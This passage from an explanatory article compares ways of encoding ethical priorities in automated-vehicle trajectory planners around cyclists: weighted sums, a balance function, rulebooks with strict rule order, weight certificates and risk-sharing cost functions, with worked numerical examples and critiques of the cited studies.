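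### Why a heavy weight is not a priority

Giving the cyclist a larger weight does not guarantee that a planner will follow the experts' ranking. Suppose the cyclist has a weight of 0.6 and the driver and policymaker have 0.2 each. An early overtake scores 0.5 for the cyclist and 1 for each of the others, for a weighted total of 0.70. Waiting for a wider stretch of road scores 0.6 for the cyclist, 0.5 for the driver and 1 for the policymaker, for a total of 0.66. The planner would choose the early overtake, although it is worse for the cyclist, who has three times the driver's weight.

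Giving the cyclist a weight of 0.9 and each of the others 0.05 would reverse this result, with waiting scoring about 0.62 and the early overtake 0.55. But if waiting raised the cyclist's score only to 0.52, the early overtake would win again. In a weighted sum, a large enough benefit to one person can always compensate for a small enough loss to another. A strict priority rules out that trade. For any fixed list of paths, a designer can find a weight large enough to put the cyclist first, but the next situation may need a larger one.

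Suryana acknowledges in the dissertation that nobody has yet built the experts' order of priorities into such a framework or tested it there.

### A balance function that cannot change the winner

The balance function is meant to stop designers from ignoring anyone. It compares the chosen weights *wᵢ* with ideal weights *wᵢ**, which are normally equal:

*B* = (1 − *D* / *N*) · *m*

*D* is the root mean square of the differences between chosen and ideal weights. *N* is the square root of the sum of the squared ideal weights. The last factor, *m*, is the smallest ratio of a chosen weight to its ideal, so it is zero if anyone's weight is zero. *B* is 1 with equal weights.

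None of these quantities depends on the path. Under given weights, *B* multiplies the scores of all four paths by the same number, so it doesn't change their ranking. Even if a designer gave the cyclist a weight of 0.001, the car would choose the same path as it would without the balance function, though the scores would be lower. If a weight is zero, every path scores zero, which is why Suryana and colleagues report that no clear preference emerges in such cases. They also suggest that a designer who wants strict compliance with the law may have to change the balance function as well as the weights, but changing it would not affect the choice as long as *B* stays positive.

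Regulators could still use the function as a warning when comparing different manufacturers' weights. But it treats equal weights as the ideal, so a manufacturer that gave the cyclist a weight of 0.6 would get the same mark as one that gave 0.6 to the driver.

The published example of that mark is also wrong. For weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, *D* is 0.189, *N* is 0.577 and *m* is 0.6, so *B* is 0.40. Suryana and colleagues give 0.487, which is the result without dividing by *N*, and the dissertation repeats it. The error does not affect which path is chosen, for the reason just given.

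Setting a minimum score for each person and checking every path against it separately would protect people better. The supervising software already has such a minimum, set at 0.7. With sensible limits for passing, a planner could first discard every path that leaves the cyclist below the minimum, then add up the scores for each remaining path.

### Rules in strict order

Another family of planners ranks rules instead of trading them off. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes one such method, which was used on self-driving cars at the company nuTonomy. Each rule is a function that measures how badly an outcome violates a requirement, with 0 for full compliance. A speed-limit rule, for instance, could multiply the time spent above the limit by the excess speed. A rulebook is a set of these rules with an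 order of priority. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule it violates more, there is a higher-priority rule that it violates less.

In one of their examples, a car has an obstacle in its lane. It can stop, squeeze past within the lane, or cross the lane boundary to leave more room. The initial rulebook ranks getting past the obstacle highest and a short path lowest. Keeping to the lane and keeping clear of the obstacle rank in between, but not against each other, so squeezing past and crossing over are not comparable. The car squeezes past if a designer ranks lane keeping above clearance, and crosses if clearance ranks higher.

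The same method can express any of the experts' rankings, for example by putting the cyclist's clearance first, lane keeping second and time third. It needs no weights, so nobody has to decide how many seconds a metre of clearance is worth.

Rulebooks also partly address Kozlovski's worry that designers invent a common unit for reasons that may not have one, because two rules can stay unranked. But the car must still choose a manoeuvre, so Censi and colleagues have developers add priorities until the order is complete. Ideally, they would like national regulations, based on public debate, to settle the conflicts that matter.

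*ScenicRules* (2026), a set of test scenarios for automated driving, offers another source of priorities. It sorts rules into groups and includes an algorithm that swaps the groups' priorities until the order best matches people's judgements of sample trajectories. For an ambulance on duty, for example, progress can rank above rules of the road. A similar exercise with experts or cyclists would give a planner better evidence than the Delft ranking of three intentions, because people would be judging the actual movements of a car.

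A strict order has its own weakness, because the smallest improvement on a higher rule outweighs any loss on a lower one. If the top rule were to keep as far from the cyclist as possible, the car would drop back until the bicycle was out of sight. Designers avoid this by setting a distance beyond which the violation is zero, such as 1.5 metres when passing. Much of the ethical judgement lies in choosing that distance, as it does in choosing the constants in the Delft formulas. Uncertainty causes a similar problem, since every overtake carries some small chance of a collision. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) extends the method to outcomes that a planner cannot predict with certainty. It also treats weighted sums as the case where all rules have equal rank. On that view, the Delft scoring gives the law, the driver's time and the cyclist's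 safety the same rank, whatever their weights.

### Can weights imitate a strict order?

Engineers often use weights even when they want a strict order of priority, because a strict order takes longer to compute. The planner has to minimise violations of the top group of rules, then of the next group without increasing violations of the first, and so on, 10 to 100 times a second. The usual shortcut is a single weighted sum with very unequal weights, such as 100 for safety, 10 for law and 1 for comfort.

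In *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC*, Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026) at Torc Robotics, a subsidiary of the lorry maker Daimler Truck, worked out when this shortcut gives the right answer. They proved that, for a well-behaved (convex) class of planning problems, a weighted sum reproduces the strict order only if the weights lie within a certain region, which depends on the situation at that moment. If the penalty grows in proportion to the violation, suitable weights exist and the computer can find them. If it grows with the square of the violation, the first few centimetres over a line are barely penalised, and no finite weight is large enough when a rule actually constrains the car.

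They tested this in a driving simulator with 25 rules. In nine of eleven types of scenario, the weights that worked were nearly equal, rather than in the customary ratio of 100 to 10 to 1. This can happen because, when some path breaks no rule, the weights only have to outweigh the incentive to drive faster and need not differ much from each other. Where the data gave a lower bound for the comfort weight, it was about 89, far above the customary 10 once all the weights are on the same scale.

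No single set of weights stayed valid through a whole episode, which is the most important finding for a cyclist-first planner. A set was typically invalid by the next time step. Hajieghrary and colleagues therefore suggest monitoring the weighted sum while using it and returning to the full step-by-step calculation when it fails, although their monitor caught only some of the failures. Their rules and problems differ from the Delft ones, so the result does not transfer directly, but it makes one fixed set of weights unlikely to keep the cyclist first from the approach to the end of an overtake.

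### Sharing out risk

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, score paths by the danger they create for each person. (The journal version appeared in 2023.) Risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the expected harm, on a scale from 0 to 1. Harm depends mainly on how abruptly the collision changes a person's speed. For road users *A* and *B* with masses *m* and speeds *v*, meeting at an angle *θ*, the change for *A* is

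Δ*v* = *m*_B / (*m*_A + *m*_B) · √(*v*_A² + *v*_B² − 2 *v*_A *v*_B cos *θ*)

If a 1,500 kg car travelling at 30 km/h hits the back of a cyclist riding at 15 km/h, and the cyclist and bicycle together weigh 90 kg, the cyclist's speed changes by about 14 km/h and the car's by less than 1 km/h. The formula therefore accounts for the cyclist's vulnerability without a special weighting factor.

The planner first checks each path against a maximum acceptable risk, and it may choose a path above that limit only if no other is available. Among the acceptable paths, it then picks the one with the lowest combined score for risk, travel time and discomfort. In an example from Geisslinger and colleagues, a car stays behind cyclists however much time it loses, because overtaking would be too risky and staying behind is possible. This approach comes closer to the Delft experts' view of safety as a precondition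 than either a pure weighted sum or a complete ranking does. But it has no separate score for the car's own crossing of a solid line, so the policymaker's reason would need its own rule.

The risk part of the cost combines four principles:

- The average risk to everyone should be low.
- The differences between people's risks should be small.
- The worst harm that anyone could suffer should be small, however unlikely it is.
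- The planner discounts the risk of people who are responsible for creating it, though never entirely.

These principles can conflict. Suppose one path exposes two people to risks of 1 and 5 in a million, and another exposes both to 5.5 in a million. The first path has an average of 3 and a difference of 4, totalling 7. The second has an average of 5.5 and no difference, totalling 5.5. If the two principles have equal weights and nothing else differs, the planner chooses the second path because its total is lower, even though it is more dangerous for both people. Philosophers call this levelling down, and it is a standard objection to valuing equality for its own sake.

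Geisslinger and colleagues tested the ethical planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios, with equal weights and without the responsibility principle. They compared it with a selfish planner that minimised only the risk to its own vehicle. The highest risks to pedestrians and cyclists were clearly lower with the ethical planner, and the vehicle itself was little worse off. In the accidents that happened in the simulation, however, vulnerable road users suffered about the same harm under both planners. The team attributes this to the small number of accidents and to inaccuracies in the risk model. The simulation also leaves out much of the interaction between a car and a cyclist, because the other road users did not react to the vehicle.

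The team does not fix the weights or the maximum acceptable risk, which it thinks society should agree on. According to Suryana and colleagues, Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) object in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* that the algorithm does not make clear how its designers selected the principles, how it resolves conflicts between them, or how its decisions fit the law and society's expectations.

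The Delft group presents its own scores as an answer to this criticism, which is fair as far as transparency goes. The formulas are simple enough to check with a calculator, and doing so shows that a car in the middle of the oncoming lane passes the policymaker's test. But the criticism also concerned how designers choose principles and settle conflicts, and the scores do not resolve that problem. They settle the conflict between the cyclist, the driver and the law with equal weights, a constant of 0.2 and a threshold of 0.7, none of which came from the experts.
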